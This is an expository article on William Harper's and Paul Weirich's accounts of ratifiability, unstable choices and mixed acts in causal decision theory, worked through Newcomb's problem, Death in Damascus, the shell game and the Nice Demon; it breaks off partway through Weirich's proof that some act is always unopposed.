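# Weirich and Harper on unstable choices and ratifiability in causal decision theory

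## What makes a choice unstable, and what is a ratifiable decision?

A choice is unstable when settling on it gives the agent a reason to prefer a different act. In the mid-1980s, William Harper and Paul Weirich both held that such instability counts against a choice. They worked in causal decision theory, which ranks acts by the results an agent can expect them to cause. Harper's *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986) cites Weirich in support of putting stability ahead of plain maximising, but they disagreed about what stability requires and what a rational agent should do when the ordinary options are unstable.

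### Two kinds of expected utility

Decision theorists usually lay out a choice as a table, with a row for each act, a column for each state of the world that the agent is unsure about, and in each cell a number, the utility of that act in that state. An act's expected utility is the average of its row, with a probability as the weight on each cell. Theorists disagree about which probability to use. Evidential expected utility weights each state by its probability conditional on the act:

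V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Causal expected utility does not let the act count as evidence about states it cannot affect. For such states the weight is simply the state's probability:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

The evidential formula comes from Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) called the quantity V an act's "desirability". James Joyce explains in the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* that conditional probabilities already reflect any influence an act has on the states, so without mentioning causes, the theory can handle a case where studying makes a student more likely to pass. Jeffrey regarded the absence of causal notions as one of the theory's main virtues.

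The two formulas come apart when an act is a sign of something it does not bring about. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the prediction was that the agent would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice people make, and let utility equal dollars. Then

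- V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

so evidential expected utility favours one box by a wide margin. For the causal calculation, let p be the agent's probability that the million is there. One box is worth 1,000,000p and both boxes are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both comes out ahead by $1,000 whatever p is, because nothing the agent does now can change what the box contains.

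The predictor does not have to be nearly this accurate. In *Decision*, a later book chapter, Jeffrey points out that one-boxing has the higher desirability whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and Harper concluded in 1978 that V measures how welcome the news of an act would be, while U measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. Causal decision theorists hold that only U should guide choice.

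### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist's decision to take both boxes is stable. An agent who decides to take both becomes nearly sure that the opaque box is empty, but taking both is still better than taking an empty box alone, so she has no reason to change her mind. Gibbard and Harper saw that other decisions are not stable in this way, and they illustrated this with an old story, which Armendt (2019) quotes in full in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

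To make this a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper supposed that Death works from an appointment book which someone wrote weeks earlier on the basis of highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. He knows all this, and he must stay or go. Harper's utilities are −100 for meeting Death and 0 for a reprieve:

| | Death seeks him in Damascus | Death seeks him in Aleppo |
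|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | −100 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | −100 |

Let p be the man's probability that Death will look in Damascus. Staying then has a causal expected utility of −100p, and going has −100(1 − p). Suppose he starts with p = 0.3. Staying scores −30 and going scores −70, so he decides to stay. But Death predicts almost perfectly, so his decision to stay is excellent evidence that the book lists Damascus, and p jumps to nearly 1. Staying now scores about −100 and going about 0, so he should go. If he then decides on Aleppo, p drops to nearly 0 and the scores swap again.

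An act is an unstable choice if, once the agent assumes that he chooses it, some alternative has higher causal expected utility. Both of the man's options are unstable. He cannot avoid this by ignoring the evidence his decision gives him, at least if Armendt is right that a rational choice should rest on all the relevant beliefs the agent has when choosing. His reasoning contains no mistake, since each calculation is correct for the beliefs he holds when he makes it.

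Evidential decision theory avoids this instability. If the man stays, Death is almost surely in Damascus, and if he goes, Death is almost surely in Aleppo, so both acts have an evidential expected utility (V) of about −100. Harper describes this as a tie between two equally bad alternatives. The tie persists as the man leans one way or the other, because V evaluates each act on the supposition that he does it, so his leaning makes no difference. But evaluating acts this way also leads evidential decision theory to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists think is plainly wrong.

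### Jeffrey's proposal

Jeffrey came to agree with the causal theorists about Newcomb's problem, but he did not want to put causes into his theory. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he tried to get their answer by evidential means. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's maxim: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." On this maxim, the agent should evaluate the options with the beliefs that the decision will produce.

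The test that goes with the maxim applies to decisions one at a time. The agent supposes that the final decision will be to do A, and on that supposition compares the desirability of actually doing A with the desirability of actually doing each of the other things. The decision is ratifiable if no other performance comes out higher. Sobel writes A* for the decision to do A, which gives

A is ratifiable if and only if V(A | A*) ≥ V(B | A*) for every alternative B,

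where V(B | A*) weights each state by its probability given both the decision for A and the performance of B.

Jeffrey's theory has only conditional probabilities to work with, so he needs to ask how good it would be to do B having finally decided on A. If the agent simply supposed that A is the act performed, the alternatives would have probability zero, and a probability conditional on something with probability zero is undefined. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this point about any attempt to compare evidential values once one act is certain, since the chosen act has a value but its competitors have none. Jeffrey separates the decision from the performance so that, even given a final decision to do A, the other acts keep some probability of being performed. His examples of how the two might differ include a non-fatal cerebral haemorrhage that stops a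 prisoner from confessing, and a secret dose of sodium pentothal that makes a prisoner confess after deciding not to. A change of mind does not count, since the decision is supposed to be final.

The separation of decision from act is also central to the proposal. On Rabinowicz's (1985) reconstruction in *Om ratifikationismen*, a decision is normally as reliable a sign of the state of the world as the act that follows it. Once the agent has taken the decision into account, the act provides no further evidence about the state. Philosophers say that the decision "screens off" the act from the state. If that holds, any remaining difference in desirability between acts must come from what they would bring about, and the agent has recovered the causal comparison without using a causal concept.

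In Newcomb's problem the method works as Jeffrey hoped. If the final decision is to take one box, the million is almost certainly there, whichever act the agent then performs. Taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000, so one-boxing fails the test. If the final decision is to take both, the opaque box is almost certainly empty. Taking both then yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing, so two-boxing passes.

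The set-up requires every alternative to have some probability, however tiny, on the supposition of every decision. Otherwise the comparison is again undefined. Rabinowicz doubts that an agent has to grant this. Anyone can fail to carry out a final decision to stay at home this evening, but can they end up at the cinema without having changed their mind?

### The prisoner's dilemma, twice

Jeffrey's favourite illustration was a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. Each may confess or stay silent, and neither can influence the other. With each year in prison counted as −1 utility, each prisoner gets −4 if both confess and −1 if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner gets 0 and the other gets −10. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. But each is nearly certain that their choices will match, so the desirability of staying silent is about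 −1 and that of confessing about −4. Under the old rule of maximising desirability, each should therefore stay silent, which Jeffrey thought was bad advice.

The ratifiability test instead favors confessing, provided that one prisoner's slips between decision and performance are independent of the other's. If one prisoner has made a final decision to confess, the other almost certainly confesses too, even if the first somehow fails to go through with it. Confessing is then worth about −4 and silence about −10, so confessing is ratifiable. If the first prisoner has made a final decision to stay silent, the other is almost certainly silent too. Confessing would then bring 0 and silence −1, so silence is not ratifiable.

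Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant that upsets this result. Suppose that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision is likely to act on the other prisoner too, and to the same effect. Now a slip is informative. If the first prisoner decides to confess and nevertheless stays silent, the other has probably slipped in the same way and is silent as well. The approximate desirabilities for the two versions are these:

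| Supposed final decision | Performance | Independent slips | Correlated slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confess | Confess | −4 | −4 |
| Confess | Stay silent | −10 | −1 |
| Stay silent | Confess | 0 | −4 |
| Stay silent | Stay silent | −1 | −1 |

If slips are correlated, a prisoner who supposes they have decided to confess expects a better result from actually staying silent (−1 against −4). A prisoner who supposes they have decided to stay silent expects nothing better than silence. Silence now passes the test and confessing fails it, although neither prisoner has gained any influence over the other and the only change is in what a prisoner could infer from a slip.

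Jeffrey thought van Fraassen's version was more plausible. Sobel disagrees, with some reason. The slips have to be things like strokes and drugs, and it is hard to see why a prisoner should believe that one of them will have a stroke if and only if the other does. But Sobel adds that plausibility hardly matters, because a single possible case in which the test gives the wrong answer refutes it as a general rule.

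He also gives a less contrived case. A film-goer would like some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes a subliminal POPCORN signal when, and only when, there is popcorn to sell, and that he will go to the lobby only if the signal moves him to. Going to the lobby would be very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there is none. Staying in his seat would be bad if there is popcorn and so-so if there is none. Since he is almost certain that there is none, it is sensible to stay in his seat.

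Jeffrey's test forbids staying. Suppose the film-goer's final decision is to go. Popcorn is then very likely, and if some accident kept him in his seat, the accident would be no evidence about the vendor's stock, so going is the better performance and the decision passes. Now suppose his final decision is to stay. If he found himself walking to the lobby anyway, the natural explanation would be that the signal had overridden his decision, in which case there is popcorn. Going therefore looks very good on this supposition too, and the decision to stay fails. This case damages the proposal more than van Fraassen's does, because the first explanation that comes to mind for the slip is one that makes it evidence about the state of the world.

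### Jeffrey's retreat and what it left open

Jeffrey defended ratifiability with confidence in 1981, but he had changed his mind by the time he was finishing the second edition. In its preface he says that the new rule gives the right solutions in "many (alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases. Sobel suspects that he inserted the aside at the last moment. Rabinowicz reports that Jeffrey restricted the proposal to cases in which the decision screens off the act, which protects it from van Fraassen's variant but gives up the claim to a general solution. In a note to *Decision*, Jeffrey says that the criterion "proved to break down in certain cases". By then he was arguing instead that Newcomb problems are not genuine decisions, because their descriptions contain enough information about correlations to fix how likely the agent is to perform each act before deliberation begins.

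Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to replace causal reasoning. Joyce notes that many causal decision theorists built it into their own theories to deal with cases like Death in Damascus, and it remained in use there after Jeffrey stopped using it. They inherited two problems from him.

Skyrms observes that Jeffrey never defined ratifiability precisely within his own system. Its role is also open to different readings. Rabinowicz takes passing the test to be both necessary and sufficient for a correct choice, while Joyce describes a first stage that eliminates unratifiable acts before the agent maximises among the rest. The test fails in the prisoners and popcorn cases for the same reason, which is that it still compares performances evidentially and so counts whatever news a slip would carry. Harper went on to compare the alternatives by causal expected utility, which removes that source of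 error but requires the agent to judge which states the acts cannot influence. Jeffrey had hoped to do without this causal judgement. Skyrms argues that an agent who can make it does not need ratifiability to solve Newcomb's problem, since maximising causal expected utility already gives the answer.

The other problem was what to do when no option is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, a final decision to stay makes going look better, and vice versa, so neither decision is ratifiable and the test gives the man no guidance. Jeffrey guessed that this could happen only to an agent whose beliefs or preferences were in some way pathological. Rabinowicz calls it a riddle why Jeffrey thought so, and the guess does not fit the man in the story, who wants to live, trusts a predictor with an excellent record, and has consistent beliefs. Harper responded by adding mixed acts, which leave the choice of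 city to a chance device, while Weirich looked for a weaker requirement that some option could still meet.

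## How did Harper use mixed acts to find a stable choice?

Harper recommended that the man in Damascus leave his choice of city to a fair coin. This is a mixed act, which gives each of the basic options, or pure acts, a fixed probability. Game theorists had long allowed mixed acts. In his 1986 paper, Harper used them to state causal decision theory in an uncontroversial way and to provide a stable choice in problems where every pure act is unstable.

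### Evaluating one act on the assumption of another

Critics complained that causal decision theory relied on obscure ideas, such as objective chances or claims about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Harper replied that game theory already contains everything the causal theorist needs. In a game where two players choose without seeing each other's choice, the other player may use any mixed act, which fixes a chance for each of that player's pure acts, B₁, B₂ and so on. The agent does not know which mixed act the other player is using, so she spreads her probability over these "chance hypotheses". Under each hypothesis, the chance of B₁ is the same whatever the agent does, because neither player can influence the other.

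Suppose the agent now assumes that she will choose A. The assumption may be evidence about the other player, in which case she shifts her probability from some chance hypotheses to others. She then works out how well an act A′ would do, leaving the chances inside each hypothesis as they were. Harper shows that the calculation reduces to a short formula for conditional causal utility:

U_A(A′) = Σᵢ P(Bᵢ | A) × U(A′, Bᵢ)

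Here A is the act taken as evidence, and A′ is the act being evaluated. If A′ is a mixed act, U(A′, Bᵢ) is the average utility of its pure acts when the other player does Bᵢ, weighted by the device's probabilities. Skyrms points out that when A and A′ are the same act, the formula gives the evidential expected utility V(A). Harper therefore disagrees with the evidential theorist only about how to evaluate the alternatives to A.

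One of his own games shows the difference. The agent's payoffs are these:

| | Other player does B₁ | Other player does B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 3 | 0 |
| A₂ | 10 | 2 |

The other player's best reply to A₁ is B₁, and to A₂ it is B₂. The agent is certain that the other player will make a best reply to whatever she does. Then V(A₁) = 3 and V(A₂) = 2, so evidential decision theory favours A₁, although A₂ has the higher payoff against either of the other player's acts. If she assumes that she will choose A₁, she is sure of B₁, and switching to A₂ would raise her payoff from 3 to 10. If she assumes that she will choose A₂, she is sure of B₂, and switching to A₁ would reduce her payoff from 2 to 0, so only A₂ is stable. Although she is certain that the acts will match, she has no control over what the other player does, so she is not simply choosing between 3 and 2.

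### The definition and the rule

Harper could now define ratifiability without Jeffrey's slips between decision and performance:

A is ratifiable if and only if U_A(A) ≥ U_A(A′) for every alternative A′.

Harper's rule is to choose, among the ratifiable acts, one with the highest unconditional causal expected utility. "Unconditional" means the agent uses the beliefs she actually has, without assuming any particular choice. Those beliefs can change while she deliberates, so the rule must specify which moment's beliefs to use. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, takes Harper to mean the last moment of deliberation.

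Harper called the restriction to ratifiable acts radical because it can exclude the act that scores highest given the agent's current beliefs. He defended it by arguing that an agent who commits herself to an unratifiable act thereby acquires evidence that the commitment is irrational. He regarded cases in which no act is ratifiable as "genuinely pathological" and was content for causal decision theory to make no recommendation in them.

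If the man in Damascus can only stay or go, his case is one of these. Harper's willingness to dismiss such cases is much easier to accept if they are rare, so his position depends heavily on his claim that mixed acts usually provide a ratifiable option.

### How deliberation can settle down

To illustrate the instability, Harper borrowed a model of deliberation from Skyrms. The agent's state of indecision is the set of probabilities she assigns to her own acts. She calculates the causal expected utility of each act, shifts some probability to the acts that look better, revises her beliefs about the world to fit, and calculates again. She is at a deliberation fixed point if further rounds would not change the probabilities of her acts.

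The model compares each act with the status quo, which is the average of the acts' utilities weighted by the agent's current probabilities for doing them. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, gives Skyrms's two conditions on a reasonable rule of revision. It must raise an act's probability only if the act is better than the status quo, and it must raise the total probability of all the acts that are better. Skyrms says that such a rule "seeks the good". One version measures how far an act exceeds the status quo, calls this its covetability, Cov(A), and sets it to zero if the act is no better. The new probability is

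P_new(A) = (k × P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + Σ Cov)

where Σ Cov is the sum of the covetabilities of all the acts. The constant k represents the agent's caution, and a larger k makes each shift in probability smaller.

Suppose the man in Damascus leans towards staying, with probability .6, and takes Death to be a perfect predictor. His probability that Death will look in Damascus is then also .6. Staying has a utility of −60 and going has a utility of −40. The status quo has a utility of .6 × (−60) + .4 × (−40) = −52, so going exceeds it by 12. With k = 100, the probability of staying falls to 60/112, or about .536. Another round brings it to about .516, and the sequence tends to .5, where staying and going have equal utility and he has no reason to lean either way.

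If k is too small, deliberation may not settle. With k = 1, the first round would take the man from .6 to about .05 and the next would take him to about .99. Users of the interactive calculator *Deliberation Dynamics*, which uses this formula, are advised to raise k if they do not reach an equilibrium. Sona Ghosh had the same problem when she ran the formula with k = 1 for Harper's later chapter *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022). In her example, an inclination to shoot is evidence of a brain lesion that would make the shot miss, and the probability of shooting ended up alternating between about .07 and .86. It converged once she made the steps progressively smaller. In an appendix to the same chapter, Skyrms proves that if deliberation is continuous and seeks the good, it always converges to the mixed fixed point in two-act problems of this type.

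At a fixed point, the man is still undecided. To get from there to an act, Harper argued that an ideally rational man whose reasoning shapes his intentions has turned himself into a chance device. If he were forced to choose, or chose on a whim, he would have an objective chance of ½ of staying, so he would carry out the half-half mixture without a coin. This step is questionable, because a man can be half confident that he will stay even though some settled trait, unknown to him, has already determined that he will. Death might know about the trait, in which case tossing a real coin would be safer than choosing on a whim.

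### Why the coin passes the test

Let M be the mixed act that gives each city a probability of ½. On the assumption that the man chooses M, suppose he thinks Death is equally likely to look in either place. Then

- U_M(stay) = −50
- U_M(go) = −50
- U_M(M) = −50

No alternative is better than M, so M is ratifiable. Unequal mixtures are not ratifiable. For example, if the man gives staying a probability of .7 and Death's probabilities match his, going has a utility of −30, which is better than the mixture's utility of .7 × (−70) + .3 × (−30) = −58.

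The man is not happy with M, which leaves him an even chance of dying, but choosing it gives him no reason to regret it. M passes the test only by a tie. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls such an act "weakly self-ratifying" because once the agent knows she has adopted it, every other mixture of the same pure acts seems just as good to her. But if she adopted one of those other mixtures, it would no longer seem best. Gibbard found this strange and was unsure what to say about it. A tie is enough under Harper's definition, which requires only that no alternative be better.

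Harper's result depends on the assumption that Death can predict which mixed act the man chooses but not how the chance device will fall. His formula includes this assumption because it gives a mixed act the average utility of its pure acts in each state, with the same weights in every state. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, uses a bet to show how such averaging can go wrong. Tom and Tim are brothers from an animal shelter, either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. A $100 bet at even odds that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But a friend proposes that you must bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. Averaging the two fair bets gives zero, but you are certain to lose $100 because Tim is the same species as Tom and you always bet on the other one.

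If Death can foresee how the coin will fall, the coin is like Tom. Death will be in whichever city the coin sends the man to, so the mixture has a utility of −100. But the man does not know which city that is. As Wolfgang Schwarz observes about this version, simply deciding to go to Aleppo would then seem to offer an even chance of survival. Both pure acts look better than the mixture, and nothing is ratifiable.

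### Richter's partner problem

Some causal theorists might accept all this for Death in Damascus and still worry that stability is an expensive thing to insist on. Reed Richter, a critic of causal decision theory, offered an example in which the safe act is unstable. Two partners choose separately, and each expects the other to choose as they do. Both get the same payoff:

| | Partner chooses A₁ | Partner chooses A₂ |
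|---|---|---|
| You choose A₁ | 10 | 100 |
| You choose A₂ | 100 | −1,000 |

Richter thought that you should obviously choose A₁ to avoid the loss of 1,000. Evidential decision theory also recommends A₁ if these are the only two acts, since V(A₁) = 10 and V(A₂) = −1,000. But if you assume that you choose A₁, you expect your partner to do so too, and A₂ would then get you 100. So A₁ is not ratifiable. A₂ is not ratifiable either, because if you assume that you choose it, switching to A₁ would bring 100 instead of a loss of 1,000.

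Harper extended Richter's assumption to mixed acts: whatever mixture you choose, you expect your partner to choose the same one. Let x be the probability that the mixture gives to A₁. The two pure acts are equally good when

10x + 100(1 − x) = 100x − 1,000(1 − x)

which makes x = 110/119, or about .9244. Each pure act then has an expected utility of about 16.8, and so does the mixture. With any other value of x, the mixture does worse than 16.8 against a partner who copies it, whereas the .9244 mixture would still get 16.8 against that partner. It is the only ratifiable act, and it beats the 10 that Richter's choice would bring.

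The extra 6.8 comes from a gamble. With independent devices, the partners both choose A₁ about 85 per cent of the time, differ about 14 per cent, and both choose A₂ just under 0.6 per cent. The gain depends on this independence. If two partners who think alike also had devices that always gave the same result, they would never differ, and the mixture would be worth about −66.

Given independence, Harper has a good reply to Richter. An evidential theorist who considers mixed acts should not choose pure A₁ either. The evidential expected utility of a mixture in this problem is 10x² + 200x(1 − x) − 1,000(1 − x)², which is also highest when x is about .9244.

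### The shell game

Skyrms had found a problem that seemed worse for Harper, because it does contain a ratifiable pure act and that act is a terrible one. A very good predictor has put money under three shells according to which shell he expects you to take:

| | Predicts shell 1 | Predicts shell 2 | Predicts shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Take shell 2 | 0 | $10 | $200 |
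| Take shell 3 | 0 | $100 | $20 |

If you assume that you take shell 2, you expect $10 under it and $100 under shell 3. If you assume that you take shell 3, you expect $20 under it and $200 under shell 2. Only shell 1 is stable, because if you assume that you take it, there is nothing under the others. With pure acts alone, under Harper's rule you would take shell 1 and get only ten cents. Yet at least one of the other shells has a higher unconditional utility unless your probability that the predictor foresaw that you would take shell 1 is above .9986.

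Harper's answer was again a mixture. Suppose that your probabilities for the predictions match your probabilities for the acts, so that if you take shell 2 with probability ⅔ and shell 3 with probability ⅓, you think the predictor has foreseen shell 2 with probability ⅔ and shell 3 with probability ⅓. Then

- shell 2 is worth ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 200 = $73.33
- shell 3 is worth ⅔ × 100 + ⅓ × 20 = $73.33
- shell 1 is worth nothing.

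The mixture is also worth $73.33, and it is ratifiable. Two acts are now ratifiable, so the agent uses the second part of Harper's rule to choose between them. According to Weirich, Skyrms gave the agent initial probabilities of ⅓ for each shell. If she thinks each prediction is equally likely, the mixture has an unconditional utility of $60 and shell 1 has about three cents, so she should choose the mixture. Shell 2 would have $70 on the same beliefs, but Harper's rule excludes it because it is unratifiable. Harper called this override radical, but it looks sensible here because an agent who settled on shell 2 would expect to find only $10.

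The rule's answer still depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If she is almost certain the predictor predicted that she would choose shell 1, the mixture's unconditional utility is close to zero, and the rule selects the ten cents.

### Five extra points for staying

Harper also considered a version of Death in Damascus in which staying is slightly more attractive, because the man could visit his mother. He added 5 to both outcomes of staying:

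| | Death seeks him in Damascus | Death seeks him in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | −95 | 5 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | −100 |

Harper says that the half-half mixture is still best and that deliberation still gets stuck at ½. He treats the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The half-half mixture yields −47.5 whichever city Death chooses, and no other mixture guarantees as much. If the man leans towards either city, Death can do more harm by going there.

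That makes half-half the safe strategy, but a safe strategy need not be ratifiable. Suppose that Death's probabilities match the man's, as the predictor's do in Harper's treatment of the shell game. If the man chooses half-half, Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying then has a utility of ½ × (−95) + ½ × 5 = −45, which is better than the mixture's −47.5, so half-half fails Harper's own test. Deliberation would not stop there either, because the man would begin to lean towards staying. The two cities are equally good only when −100q + 5 = −100(1 − q), where q is the probability that Death looks in Damascus, so q = .525. If the probabilities match, the fixed point and the ratifiable mixture both give staying a probability of .525, and Harper's claim that deliberation gets stuck at ½ is mistaken.

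Half-half is ratifiable, however, if the man believes that Death, having foreseen a half-half mixture, looks in Damascus with probability .525. The man's mixture and Death's then form an equilibrium of the zero-sum game, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Weirich notes a similar result in the shell game if the predictor cares only about being right. The agent's equilibrium mixture of shells 2 and 3 is then half-half, while the predictor's is ⅔ and ⅓.

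| Problem | Stable mixture if the probabilities match | Stable mixture in equilibrium | Value of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | ½ on staying | ½ on staying | −50 |
| The same, with +5 for staying | .525 on staying | ½ on staying | −47.5 |
| Shell game | ⅔ on shell 2, ⅓ on shell 3 | ½ on shell 2, ½ on shell 3 | $73.33 |

A mixture is ratifiable only if choosing it leaves the agent with beliefs on which its pure acts have equal expected utility. Harper's definition determines what those beliefs must be, but which mixture produces them depends on how the predictor responds to people who randomise. Plommer makes the same point about a game-show problem much like the +5 case, where the description has to include how the host treats contestants who randomise. Harper acknowledged at the end of his paper that an agent's probabilities given a mixture might not match the mixture's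 weights, and that this could have various results. But he did not connect this with his Damascus example, where he moved from one assumption to the other without saying so.

The equilibrium assumption also needs more defence than the matching one. Once the man has chosen half-half, Death does equally well in either city, so he has no reason to favour Damascus by exactly .525 to .475. In a note, Harper refers to a manuscript in which he argued that reasoning about best replies can support commitment to an equilibrium of this weak kind. If the man has no such argument and thinks only that Death will copy his odds, then after choosing half-half he will think it would have been better to stay in Damascus, because he could have seen his mother.

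## Where did Weirich agree with Harper, and what did he propose instead?

Weirich accepted most of Harper's position, including the view that a rational choice should ordinarily be ratifiable. But he wanted an answer for the man in Damascus who has no coin to toss. So he weakened the stability requirement and added a second kind of expected utility, close to the evidential theorist's, for choosing among the acts that meet the weaker requirement.

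### The exchange in order

Richter began the discussion with objections to causal decision theory, published in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 1984. Weirich took them up in the same journal in *Decision Instability* (1985). In later notes, he describes the paper as presenting a version of ratificationism suited to causal decision theory. Joyce says in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2011) that Weirich's paper discusses cases much like Death in Damascus, where no act is ratifiable. Joyce also cites it, with work by Harper and Sobel, for the view that an agent can rationally choose an act only if it is ratifiable.

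The philosopher Ellery Eells's comment, *Weirich on Decision Instability* (1985), appeared directly after Weirich's paper in the same issue. According to Weirich, it includes a problem, similar to the shell game, in which Eells's intuition goes against the rule that Weirich later adopted. Weirich replies only that intuitions about the shell game itself support the rule.

Harper cited Weirich's *Decision Instability*, then still forthcoming, in a note to his 1986 paper. He cited it only for the priority of ratifiability over maximising, not for Harper's full rule, which Weirich criticised later that year in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*. Harper was also the commentator when Weirich presented an early version of *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* at the 1986 Western meeting of the American Philosophical Association. In the published version, Weirich (1988) called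 Harper's proposal one of the most elegant available, but objected that it works only under restrictions, such as mixed acts being freely available.

If Joyce describes the 1985 paper correctly, Weirich had relaxed his view by 1986. That year he discussed a version of Death in Damascus in which one city is somewhat better than the other when Death predicts correctly. He said the better city is the rational choice even though it is not ratifiable, because the alternative that beats it is not ratifiable either.

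### What Weirich assumed

Weirich calls a decision problem "dynamic" when carrying out one of the options would change the agent's beliefs or desires in a way that changes the options' expected utilities. In all his examples, a predictor bases a prediction on the agent's disposition to choose. The agent is certain the predictor is accurate, and she cannot randomise, perhaps because the world is deterministic or because someone imposes a heavy penalty for it.

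He also idealises the agent. She knows every truth she could work out by reasoning alone, so calculating an expected utility never gives her new information. Weirich thereby sets aside Skyrms's model of deliberation. Her thinking takes no time, so she decides on the evidence she has at the moment of decision. But Weirich does not assume that she knows what she will choose, or even that she will choose rationally.

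### Two objections to Harper's rule

Weirich's first objection uses the Nice Demon, a case from Skyrms in which an accurate predictor arranges a reward for anyone who acts as predicted:

| | Demon predicts A | Demon predicts B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 2 |

Both acts are ratifiable. Assuming the agent chooses A, she would lose 1 by switching to B, and assuming she chooses B, she would lose 2 by switching to A. Weirich thinks that B is the rational choice, since an agent who chooses B is certain to get 2, while one who chooses A is certain to get only 1.

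Harper's rule does not always recommend B. Let p be the agent's probability, just before she decides, that the demon has predicted A. Then

- U(A) = p
- U(B) = 2(1 − p)

and A comes out ahead whenever p is more than ⅔. Skyrms uses the case with p = 0.9, which gives A 0.9 and B 0.2. Mixing does not help. If the demon's probabilities match the agent's, a mixture with ⅔ on A is also ratifiable, but its unconditional expected utility is ⅔ whatever p is. One of the pure acts does better except when p is exactly ⅔.

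Weirich argued that expected utilities from the last moment of deliberation are out of date when the agent decides, because they leave out what the agent learns from the decision itself. He proposed comparing ratifiable acts by using, for each act, the beliefs the agent expects to have if she performs it.

This objection rests partly on Weirich's reading of Harper's rule as referring to that last moment, but applying the rule at an earlier moment would not support choosing B here. A Skyrms-style deliberator who starts with p above ⅔, and whose probabilities for the predictions match those for her acts, only leans further towards A. The objection depends more on the assumption that thought is instantaneous. Weirich grants that Harper's recommendation may be plausible if thinking takes time, because it may then be appropriate for a decision to fit the evidence the agent had slightly earlier.

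A causal theorist might also deny that B is the right choice when p is 0.9, because the agent is then 90 per cent sure that the reward goes with A, and she cannot move it. Joyce complains that evidential decision theory assesses each act on the supposition that the agent does it, so different acts are judged from different states of belief. Weirich's comparison of A with B also judges the two acts from different states of belief. In his defence, an agent who is certain that the demon is accurate is also certain that she will not choose B and get nothing, so it is hard to persuade her that B is the risky act.

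The second objection concerns problems without mixed acts. In these, Harper's rule gives no recommendation in Death in Damascus and selects the wrong act, taking the ten-cent shell, in the shell game. Harper's dismissal of pathological cases covers only Death in Damascus, because the shell game has a ratifiable act even without mixing. Weirich holds that some choices in these problems are intuitively rational and that a comprehensive rule should select them.

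### Two goals, in order of priority

To find such a rule, Weirich first asked what would make a choice optimal, leaving uncertainty aside. He distinguished between two goals. One is to get the best consequences from the choice, holding fixed everything before it. The other is to have the best life as a whole, including the earlier circumstances that go with the choice. To compare whole lives, Weirich started from an "independence point", a time before the agent is disposed to choose one way or the other, and reconstructed the events that would lead to each act. In Newcomb's problem, the history that leads to taking one box includes a disposition to take one box, a matching prediction and a million dollars.

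Weirich thought that pursuing either goal alone leads to mistakes. If the agent holds the past fixed, her ranking of the acts depends on her disposition, even when the disposition and the act are each best only given the other, as in the Nice Demon. If she compares whole lives, she pays too little attention to what her acts can cause, and she ends up taking one box. He therefore gave the causal goal priority. The agent first discards acts that do badly by their consequences, and then picks the best whole life from those that remain.

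If the first step demanded full ratifiability, it would sometimes discard everything. Weirich's requirement is weaker. Suppose that A′ looks better than A on the assumption that the agent chooses A. She can ask where switching would lead. There is a path from A′ back to A if she can get there through a series of acts in which each is at least as good as the one before, on the assumption that she chooses the one before. Weirich says that in such a case the pursuit of better consequences is futile by its own standard, so the attraction of A′ is no objection to A. Hence:

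A′ opposes A if and only if U_A(A′) > U_A(A) and there is no path from A′ back to A.

An act is unopposed if no alternative opposes it. Every ratifiable act is unopposed, since no alternative beats it on the assumption that it is chosen, but an unratifiable act can be unopposed too.

The second step ranks the unopposed acts by backtracking expected utility, which values an act together with the earlier circumstances that would have gone with it. When the agent is certain that the predictor is accurate, this is the act's payoff when the predictor has foreseen it, so in Weirich's examples it equals the evidential expected utility. But Weirich uses it because he wants to evaluate acts independently of the agent's present disposition, and he does not treat an act's news value as a reason for choosing it. He admits that he lacks a developed theory of independence and confines himself to cases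 where intuitions about it are fairly clear, so the rule is incomplete wherever it is uncertain how far back the agent should go.

### Why some act is always unopposed

Weirich proved that every decision problem with a finite number of options has at least one unopposed act:

1. Take any act, A₁. If nothing opposes it, the search is over. Otherwise some A₂ opposes it, which means that there is no path from A₂ to A₁.
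2. A₁ cannot oppose A₂ in return. To do so it would have to be better than A₂ on the assumption of A₂, and that step would itself be a path from A₂ to A₁.
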